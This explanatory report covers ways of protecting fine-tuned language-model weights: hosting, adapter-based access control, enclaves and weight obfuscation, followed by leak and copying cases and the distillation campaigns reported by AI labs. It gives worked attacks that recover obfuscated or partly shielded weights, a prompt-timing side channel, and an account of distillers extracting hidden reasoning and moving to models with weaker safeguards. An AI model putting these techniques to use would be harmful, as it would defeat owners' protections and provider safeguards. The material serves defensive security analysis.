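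Revoking one customer's access is no easier. Everyone at the same level of a tiered model shares a key, so Norvane can't tell from a leaked copy who leaked it, or cancel one customer's key without cancelling everyone's. If each customer had a separate key that took up 5% of the weights, twenty keys would use them all. El Feghali and colleagues say only that real deployments will need careful key management.

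An authorised customer can share the unlocked model without sharing the key. Once the customer has made the swaps, the model works without a key, and the customer can save it, fine-tune it or give it to someone else. A recipient could probably work out most of the key by comparing the unlocked file with the public one and noting which pieces had moved. A more cautious customer could distil the unlocked model into another one, and Norvane would have no query log to check.

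## Tests of keeping weights hidden on hosted or customer-owned machines

Norvane could avoid these leaks by never giving customers weights they can read. It could run the model on its own servers, or install it on customers' machines in a form they can use but not inspect.

### What hosting protects

Customers of a hosted model can't merge its weights or fine-tune away a refusal, but they can still train a copy on its answers. They also have to trust Norvane with their data. If Norvane rents its servers, the cloud company may be able to read both the data and the weights.

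Some organisations restrict the use of hosted AI, and *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) cites JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs as examples. It also lists three aims that are hard to combine: hiding customers' data without exposing the model, leaving the answers unchanged, and adding little computation.

### Giving each user the right adapters

A host may also need to keep some users away from some of the knowledge. A single model trained on all of Norvane's reports has no reliable way to do this. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, divide the training data into groups and store what the model learns from them in separate LoRA adapters. The service then uses only the adapters that a user has permission to reach. In simplified form, user u gets the weights

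Wᵤ = W + Σ BᵢAᵢ, summed over every group i that u may see

Suppose Norvane trains one adapter on routine maintenance, another on rare seal failures and a third on a water company's private reports. Ordinary customers get the first, premium customers get the first two, and the water company gets the first and third. No prompt from an ordinary customer can extract what only the third adapter contains, because the service hasn't loaded it for them. Locket's refusal adapters offer less protection, since the underlying model has every feature. Separate adapters also make deletion easier, because if the water company withdraws a report, Norvane can retrain just one small adapter.

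El Feghali and colleagues describe FlexOlmo as doing something similar with larger pieces. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its parts are separate modules, and a router selects which of them process each token. The modules are trained independently, and an operator can include or exclude each one. For example, Norvane and a bearing manufacturer could each train a module, and a service could offer customers either or both.

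*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that role-specific adapters become expensive to run and maintain as the number of roles grows. Training one adapter per data group instead reduces this problem, since ten adapters can cover all 1,024 combinations of permissions for ten groups. However, the service then has to combine adapters that may interfere with one another. *PermDoRA* (2026) merges the adapters a user is allowed to access into a single adapter, and uses membership inference to test how well the result keeps the data groups apart. It offers no formal privacy guarantee.

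*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) tests leakage between permission levels more directly. Its system, also called LOCKET but unrelated to the earlier Locket, uses key tokens in the prompt to choose an adapter. The tests used Enron emails, European human-rights cases and Yelp reviews, with Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models. With a valid key, the models worked about as well as unprotected ones, and with a wrong or missing key they leaked much less personal information. However, the paper notes that the system controls only which adapter answers, not what that adapter has learned. A premium customer could still extract an engineer's telephone number from the seal-failure adapter. The paper also leaves defending the router against adaptive attacks to future work.

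Separate adapters are little use if the server software lets one user reach another's data. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found a flaw in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, that let one authenticated user restore another's saved conversation. The attack worked in all 200 trials. They also found that response times can reveal how another user's prompt began. A server may store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second reply then starts sooner, so a user can guess the opening of someone else's prompt and check the guess by timing the reply. The researchers could distinguish reused openings from new ones perfectly, even over the internet.

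Neither leak exposes weights, but a restored conversation might contain answers from an adapter that the second user is not authorised to use. In July 2026, the team counted nearly 34,000 publicly reachable servers running llama.cpp or Ollama, a similar program.

### Sealing the whole model in an enclave

A customer that must keep its data on site needs the model on its own machine. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to hide the weights from the customer even there. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024), in *Fortify Your Foundations*, explain how a company can install a model in an enclave on a rented server:

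1. The enclave starts and produces a signed report with a hash, a short code calculated from the software it is running.
2. The company uses a verification service to confirm that the enclave is genuine and that the hash matches the expected software. This check is called attestation.
3. The company sends the enclave a key, which it uses to decrypt the model.
4. Users send their prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

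Norvane could follow the same steps on a customer's machine. It would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but not the customer's administrators. Unlike with hosting, Norvane could not watch for bulk querying. It could instead write a query limit into the sealed software, and attestation would show if someone had removed it.

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters entirely inside two kinds of Intel enclave, and the models ran less than 10% slower. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing. But the 10% figure is relative to the same processor without an enclave, and companies usually run language models on graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster.

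Many enclaves are also too small for Norvane's model, which needs 16 gigabytes. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 128 megabytes for early versions of Intel's SGX and 16 to 64 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones. Newer server processors can protect 16 gigabytes, and some recent GPUs, including Nvidia's Hopper range, have their own protection. Saini and colleagues say that limited availability still limits their use.

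Enclaves can also leak information. Saini and colleagues cite attacks that used timing, memory access patterns or power consumption to infer users' inputs or model secrets. A customer who owns the machine has plenty of time to try such attacks.

### Hiding only the first layers

If the whole model won't fit in an enclave, Norvane could put a few layers there and leave the rest readable. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, called SOLID. It hides the first few layers and lets customers fine-tune the others, whereas earlier designs for small models hid the last layer.

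*Position* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports attacks on both arrangements. The attacker had access to the visible layers, replaced the hidden ones with randomly initialised layers, and trained the rebuilt model on the original's responses to 51,000 questions. The table shows the rebuilt model's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, programming and mathematics.

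| Model | Last layers hidden | First layers hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Even the scores of around 22% overstate the attacker's success, because nearly all of the marks come from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which can be answered correctly by guessing. With the first layers of Llama2-70B hidden, the rebuilt model solved almost no mathematics or programming problems. SOLID hid 2.5% of that model's layers according to the results table, but 1.25% according to the text.

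The early layers matter because a mistake in them affects every later layer. Huang and colleagues also analyse an idealised model made of infinitely many attention layers. They prove that if an attacker replaces a layer before a certain depth with an inexact copy from a randomised training process, the lists of numbers for different tokens all end up as multiples of one another. Lists such as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) differ only in size, so the model has lost most of what distinguishes one word from another. There is no such guarantee for hiding a layer beyond that depth.

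Real models have a similar threshold, but its position varies. Hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth in Llama2-7B kept the rebuilt model's score near 20%. In Phi-2, hiding worked well only for the very first layers.

To decide how many layers to hide, the team replaces the first l layers with random numbers and measures the model's prediction error before any retraining. If this error is D(l), and D(all) is the error when every layer is random, SOLID uses the smallest l for which

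D(l) ≥ 0.95 · D(all)

This saves simulating a full attack for every possible choice.

Customers can fine-tune the visible layers on their own data, because training corrections travel backwards from the output and never have to pass through the hidden layers at the start of the model. On six subjects, including medicine, law and finance, the results were within 4% of those from fine-tuning every layer. Hiding more layers leaves fewer to adjust. When the team raised the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B from one to five, the model's accuracy after training on mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

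SOLID would protect Norvane far less than the table suggests. The attacker in these tests replaced the hidden layers with random numbers, which makes sense only if the secret model has no public relative. Norvane's attacker could instead use the first layers of the public base model, which differ from Norvane's only by the fine-tuning change. The visible layers would already contain the rest of that change. The team didn't test this attack, although the models it treated as secret were public.

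### Disguising the weights and reusing the noise

A different approach keeps every layer's true weights secret but lets a fast, untrusted GPU do most of the computation. Before the model leaves the enclave, a program disguises its weights, for example by shuffling their order. The enclave holds the key and rearranges the numbers passing through the model to match.

The GPU's owner could work out the shuffling by watching those numbers, so the enclave adds random noise to them. If a is a list of numbers entering a layer, m the noise and W the weights, the GPU calculates (a + m)W, and the enclave recovers the right answer by subtracting the effect of the noise:

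(a + m)W − mW = aW

The difficulty is that calculating mW takes as much work as the calculation the enclave was trying to avoid. Some designs therefore prepare a few noise lists n₁ … nₖ in advance, along with their effects, and mix them in random proportions:

m = Σᵢ αᵢnᵢ and mW = Σᵢ αᵢ(nᵢW)

This is fast, but Saini and colleagues showed that it breaks the protection. Because only the proportions change each time and the underlying lists stay the same, the noise can vary in only K independent ways.

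Suppose a layer handles three numbers and K = 1. The attacker, who controls everything outside the enclave, sends (0, 0, 0) twice and gets back (4, 4, 4), then (7, 7, 7). The noise evidently adds the same amount to every position. The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (5, 6, 5). Subtracting 5 from each number leaves (0, 1, 0), which shows that the first number has moved to second place. Two more queries reveal the other positions. A real attack works the same way, using slightly more than K queries to learn the noise and then one for each position.

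Saini and colleagues simulated this attack on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, a published design, with K = 10.

| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

The attack succeeded every time the attacker had made enough queries to learn all the noise, and failed otherwise. At the rate in the table, recovering the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The recovered model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected original, because it no longer needed the enclave.

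The paper offers no fast fix. Preparing more noise lists only lengthened the attack, and using a random selection of them each time just increased the number of queries the attack needed. Fresh noise for every calculation would remove the flaw, but it was 37 to 55 times slower in the team's tests. With a 128-token prompt, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.6 seconds using prepared noise. The test program used only one processor thread, so better software might narrow the gap.

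A fully shielded model doesn't have this flaw, because the enclave never hands masked calculations to an untrusted chip, but its protection still depends on the enclave's hardware being secure. Saini and colleagues assumed a perfect enclave, so their attack would work even if that hardware had no weaknesses.

### Disguises that the public base gives away

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found another weakness, which arises when the secret model comes from a public base. They showed that the disguises in seven published designs are all special cases of

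W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S changes a few individual weights, L adds low-rank noise, D rescales the columns of the matrix and Π shuffles them. These operations are popular because the enclave can reverse them cheaply.

None of these disguises hides the direction of a column of weights very well. If a column is (3, 4) and the disguise doubles it, the result, (6, 8), still points the same way. An attacker who finds (3.1, 4) in the public base model can match the two columns, wherever the shuffling has put them.

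The team's attack, Collapse, needs several versions of the disguised weights. Most recent designs supply them by changing the disguise regularly, which was meant to make attacks harder. The attacker records these versions, lines up their columns and compares four of them to remove the low-rank noise. The attacker then matches the columns to the public base, estimates their original sizes and fine-tunes the result on a set of the target's answers at most 1% as large as the target's training set.

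Collapse was tested on BERT, an image classifier and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. When all the disguises were combined, the rebuilt models averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the true weights. An attacker with only the public base model and the same small dataset reached 62.5%, which represents full shielding because this attacker uses none of the disguised weights.

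The proposed repair blends each column with another and does the same to the rows, so that no column keeps its own direction. It cut the rebuilt models' average to 62.2% and runs about as fast as the best earlier design. That average includes some large differences. On one sentiment test, the smaller Qwen model still reached 66.9% with the disguised weights, compared with 51.2% without them.

Zhou and colleagues say they tested the repair only against the original version of Collapse. An obvious next attack would be to search for the blending that brings the disguised weights closest to the public base, much as Guo and colleagues did to defeat MergeLock. Blending both rows and columns makes this search harder, but nobody has shown that it makes it impossible.

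It might seem simpler for Norvane to leave the public base on the GPU and put only its small adapter in the enclave. But if the customer can see a layer's input x and its correct output y, then

y − xW = xBA

Since W is public, the customer can calculate the left-hand side and, with enough different inputs, recover BA exactly. Norvane would therefore also have to disguise the numbers passing through each layer, which brings back the problem of calculating the effect of the noise.

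### Hiding the model and the data from each other

Sometimes a customer wants to fine-tune a supplier's secret model without revealing its own data. In offsite tuning, the supplier sends the customer a smaller, distilled version of the model. The customer trains adapter layers on this version, and the supplier adds them to the full model on its own server. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, point out that the customer receives an approximate copy of the model and still has to send the supplier its later queries. In their comparison on GPT2-XL, offsite tuning scored 19.9% on one set of questions, compared with 32.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On two other sets, the methods scored within one percentage point of each other.

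ObfuscaTune instead runs the model on a third company's cloud, with a small part of it in an enclave. Before the input X and weights W leave the enclave, it multiplies them by a random matrix R and its inverse, which cancel out:

(XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW

The GPU computes the right result without access to X or W. Frikha and colleagues use matrices that only rotate or reflect lists of numbers, because other random matrices magnify rounding errors. GPT2-XL scored 32.6% on the same questions with these matrices, slightly above its score with ordinary fine-tuning, but zero with unrestricted random matrices. About 5% of the model's parameters stayed in the enclave.

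These results show that the calculation works, but they don't show that it is secure, because the team used a second GPU in place of the enclave and ran no attacks. The team argues that an outsider can't recover W because many combinations of inputs and weights would give the same results. This may hold for a model with no closely related public model. If W is a fine-tuned version of a public matrix, the method that defeated MergeLock should also recover W approximately.

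*NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) protects only the customer. The customer runs the first and last few blocks of an open-weight programming model, and a cloud company runs the middle. The cloud company receives lists of numbers instead of text, and the customer makes these harder to decode by randomising how its copy represents each token. Performance on a difficult programming test fell by less than two points, and the customer did about a tenth of the computing needed to run the whole model. Norvane could use the same arrangement if it put all its fine-tuning in the middle blocks, although NOIR wasn't designed or tested to keep those blocks secret from customers.

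### Comparing the options

| Option | What stays secret | Who or what must be trusted | Speed | Freedom to customise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Weights, from customers | The host, with customers' data | Normal | Whatever the host offers |
| Hosting with separate adapters | Weights, and data groups the user may not reach | The host and its access controls | Near normal, but upkeep grows with the number of adapters | A new adapter for each data group |
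| Whole model in an enclave | Weights, and data from the machine's administrators | The chip's manufacturer and the sealed software | Under 10% slower on a processor; GPU support still limited | Whatever the sealed software allows |
| First layers in an enclave | A few layers; little if the base is public | The chip's manufacturer | Most layers run unprotected | High, in the visible layers |
| Disguised weights on a GPU | Little against the known attacks; the latest repair needs tougher tests | The chip's manufacturer and the disguise | 18 tokens per second instead of 240 in one test | Little |
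| Offsite tuning | The full model, but not a distilled version; training data, but not later queries | The supplier, with queries | Normal once trained | Adapter layers only, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy |
| ObfuscaTune | Model and data, if the disguise holds | The chip's manufacturer and an untested disguise | Slowed by transfers in and out of the enclave | LoRA fine-tuning |
| NOIR | The customer's prompts and generated code | The customer's randomised tokens | Depends on the connection to the cloud | First and last blocks, and optionally an adapter in the middle |

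Hosting is Norvane's best choice for customers willing to send their data, because Norvane can watch for copying and cut off access. For other customers, it should run the whole model inside an enclave on hardware with enough protected memory, even if answers are slower. Its 8-billion-parameter model is small enough for this. Faster designs that protect only part of the model leave material outside the enclave that a customer can compare with the public base model.

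## Recorded leaks, disputed copies and distillation campaigns

Even a sound enclave would not help Norvane if an intruder copied the weights from its own storage, as happened to NovelAI, or if an early customer's employee posted an unprotected version online, as happened to Mistral.

### Two leaked models

NovelAI, an American company that began by selling AI-written stories, launched an image generator in October 2022, built by fine-tuning the open-weight model Stable Diffusion on anime-style illustrations. Customers could use the model only through NovelAI's website, but within days copies of its weights were spreading through file-sharing networks. NovelAI announced that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories on 6 October, and that the leak contained proprietary software and source code.

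Hobbyists already had the software to run NovelAI's model because its architecture was almost the same as Stable Diffusion's. The developer of a popular free interface soon added support for the extra components that came with it. Other people merged its weights with those of their own models, and hobbyists widely regard it as an ancestor of many later anime models. NovelAI lost exclusive use of the model because it could not recall the files, but it kept selling subscriptions and released two newer image models in 2023.

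In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a hosted service. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had made the leaked model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

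The leaked files were quantised, meaning they stored each weight in fewer bits. The largest was just under 50 gigabytes, whereas 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 140. Quantisation loses some precision, but users soon converted the files back into a format suitable for training, then fine-tuned the model and merged it with other models.

Mensch said the leaked version carried a watermark, but did not explain how it worked or whether it had identified the employee. He did not publicly demand the files' removal, and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit. He could be relaxed because Mistral was already working on better models. A leak would probably hurt Norvane for longer, since knowledge of how pump seals fail goes out of date more slowly than a general-purpose language model.

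### Errors in common

In a dispute over copying, the owner has to show that the other model came from theirs. Similarity alone doesn't prove this, because both models may have started from the same public base.

In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its code and settings closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had published about a week earlier. Both models used Llama 3 for language, so some similarity was to be expected.

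The more convincing evidence came from ancient Chinese writing. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read characters on bamboo strips in Tsinghua's collection, using unpublished images that the team had scanned and labelled itself. Llama3-V could also read these characters. On 1,000 of the images, the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time, while the team found no matching answers between other pairs of models based on Llama 3. MiniCPM made 194 errors and Llama3-V made 236, and 182 of these errors overlapped. The team also reported that adding random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

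The developers of Llama3-V first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer. Two of them then apologised, withdrew the model and said that the third had written the code and that they had failed to check it.

Norvane could look for similar evidence in its own failure reports. If an engineer had misdiagnosed one unusual fault for years, a rival's model that repeated the mistake would be suspicious. But the rival need not have copied the weights, because a model trained on the answers of Norvane's model might learn the same error. Examining the rival's weights could help to show whether its model was copied or distilled.

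### Whether Pangu came from Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, in June 2025. A few days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it by continuing to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), based the claim on a simple test:

1. Take the attention matrices in every layer of both models.
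2. Calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
3. Rescale each model's figures, so that only the pattern from layer to layer counts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two patterns.

If aₗ and bₗ are the figures for layer l in the two models, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all the layers, the correlation is

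r = Σₗ (aₗ − ā)(bₗ − b̄) / √[Σₗ (aₗ − ā)² · Σₗ (bₗ − b̄)²]

A value of 1 means the patterns have exactly the same shape. Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, which the group considered too high for independently trained models.

The test discards nearly all the information in the weights. Suppose the standard deviations of the weights in each layer are 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040 in one three-layer model, and 0.010, 0.016 and 0.020 in another. The correlation is 0.99, even though the models might not have a single weight in common. Any two models whose standard deviations rise steadily from the first layer to the last will score highly, and similar architectures or training methods could produce that pattern.

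Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied continuing the training of another company's model. It said Pangu's architecture was its own, it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the open-source code it had used carried the required notices. Pangu's developers also ran HonestAGI's test on other models and reported correlations of 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company, and 0.84 between Baichuan2-13B and Pangu. Both were lower than the correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5, but high enough to show that a correlation near 0.9 is weak evidence of copying until someone has measured many unrelated pairs. The paper gave no reliable false-alarm rate.

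An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that one of Huawei's teams had repackaged competitors' models, but gave no publicly verifiable proof. Neither the allegation nor the correlation establishes where Pangu came from.

### A test with a known error rate

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe a better way to compare weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their method relies on the order of the hidden units in a layer, which is arbitrary because shuffling the units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

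The basic test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity s between the two models, comparing the weights position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this T times, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar as the original. If there are k of them, calculate

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

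With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.01, which occurs when no shuffled copy is as similar as the original. Independent models produce this result at most 1% of the time, assuming that the initial weights and the training method treat all the units in a layer alike, which is normally reasonable. Testing 200 unrelated pairs at this threshold should still produce about two false alarms, so a serious accusation needs a much smaller p.

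Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including models that had gone through long fine-tuning. Shuffling a stolen model's units would defeat the basic test, so a second version matches the units of the two models twice, using different sets of weights each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It can handle deliberate disguises and some changes of architecture, and it can find individual layers copied from one model to another. The team gives no exact guarantee for this version's false-alarm rate, but in experiments its output behaved much like a true p-value.

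This kind of independence test would have suited the Pangu dispute better than a correlation of standard deviations. Norvane could not rely on it alone, because a rival that honestly fine-tuned the same public base would also fail it, since both models would derive from that base. Norvane would have to subtract the base from both models and compare what each company had changed, or look for a mark it had planted. If the rival had trained a different base on Norvane's answers, the two models' weights would probably show no relationship.

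### Anthropic's February account

The largest recorded cases of copying involve models' answers rather than their weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning.

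Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts at once. These networks mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

A single request from a distillation campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of near-copies arrive through hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and synchronise their requests. Account monitoring therefore covers links between accounts as well as the content of each account's requests.

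Anthropic said it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the servers involved, with some confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could later compare the traffic with the company's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

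These claims are specific, and some would be hard to explain by chance, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same post to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. A disclosure to a US House committee by OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, gives the claims some support. According to Just Security, it described similar activity by DeepSeek employees.

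### Larger campaigns in the summer

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. For five of them it gave the number of exchanges:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380, in one ten-day operation |
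| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273, in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly three million exchanges a day. Anthropic says the campaign targeted Claude's hidden reasoning and that Alibaba used the results in training three generations of its Qwen models.

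The counts include several different activities, so they do not measure how many training examples each company obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

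The forwarded requests contained private material that the customers had meant for another company. It included internal code and working passwords from large Chinese companies, and the specifications and strategic aims of one company's flagship AI programme. Anthropic could describe this material because a model's host can read what customers send.

SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect such records. A rival might likewise buy Norvane's answers from one of its customers, and Norvane would see only normal use by a paying account.

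Logs of questions and answers normally stop before training begins, but some of these also covered training work. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used it to score training data. These records give Anthropic stronger evidence of what the answers were for than a count of suspicious requests would.

At the end of September, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The report dates the first activity to early July and says that the operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July,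 when it says it stopped the operation. It has since fixed the flaw that made the extraction possible.

Users averaged four prompts each over those two days, so a limit on each account's use would have caught very little. OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across thousands of accounts. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to add any, citing security. This makes its attribution weaker than Anthropic's, at least for outside readers.

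### The US advisory and the replies

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, the White House's science office issued a memorandum in April 2026 describing deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign organisations, mainly in China. In September, three American security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

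Most of the capabilities on its lists are general, such as programming, mathematics and reasoning. A few are closer to a specialised product, including legal work in DeepSeek's case and customer-service dialogue in Alibaba's.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data from American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 that August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, which might explain some entries, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have downloaded freely. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the lists with care.

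The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The Trump administration had made a similar accusation in July. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) saw no evidence for the distillation claims, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report supplied some of the missing detail about Moonshot, but says the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus models. It names Fable as a target only in its account of Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards.

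Technical innovation and distillation can both contribute to a model. Logs can show that a company collected millions of answers, but not how much those answers improved its model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of that improvement as the core question. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the collected data, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

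NSA, CISA and FBI make three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share information between model providers, cloud companies and resellers, because a campaign spread across several services may look small on each.

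Like the noise that Caliber adds to scores, altered answers could harm honest customers whom a provider flags by mistake. Sharing information would have helped with the campaigns that used several providers, but it would help Norvane less, which may be the only company in its field with a model worth copying.

### The claimed cut of 90 to 99%

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower version of the claim, that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This version covers only Claude's reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting many of its answers.

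Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because it is better training material. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The difference is considerable, but neither score shows how much the student improved through training. The student trained on summaries still solved most of the problems, whereas training on summaries ruined the small students of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov.

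Anthropic uses three kinds of defence. The first limits what customers can do with the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation around it, and for one model, only the organisation that made the request can use the record. The second is a pair of classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning, with a reported false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The third makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive by tightening the limits on offending accounts and charging for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

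With these measures, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly block up to 10,000 of every 10 million customer requests. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that customers can have legitimate reasons to edit earlier parts of a conversation, but it has extended the restriction on such edits to every account that uses its newest models. According to 许, the company also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens.

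The 90 to 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Anthropic counted. A provider can measure extraction only by the distillers it has found, so an undetected campaign would not lower the figure. Some copying may also have moved elsewhere. Anthropic says that after failing with Fable, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

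OpenAI reports a similar improvement from an internal test. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that OpenAI used six AI models as attackers in the test and has banned between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the extraction defences and the bans as layers that reinforce one another.

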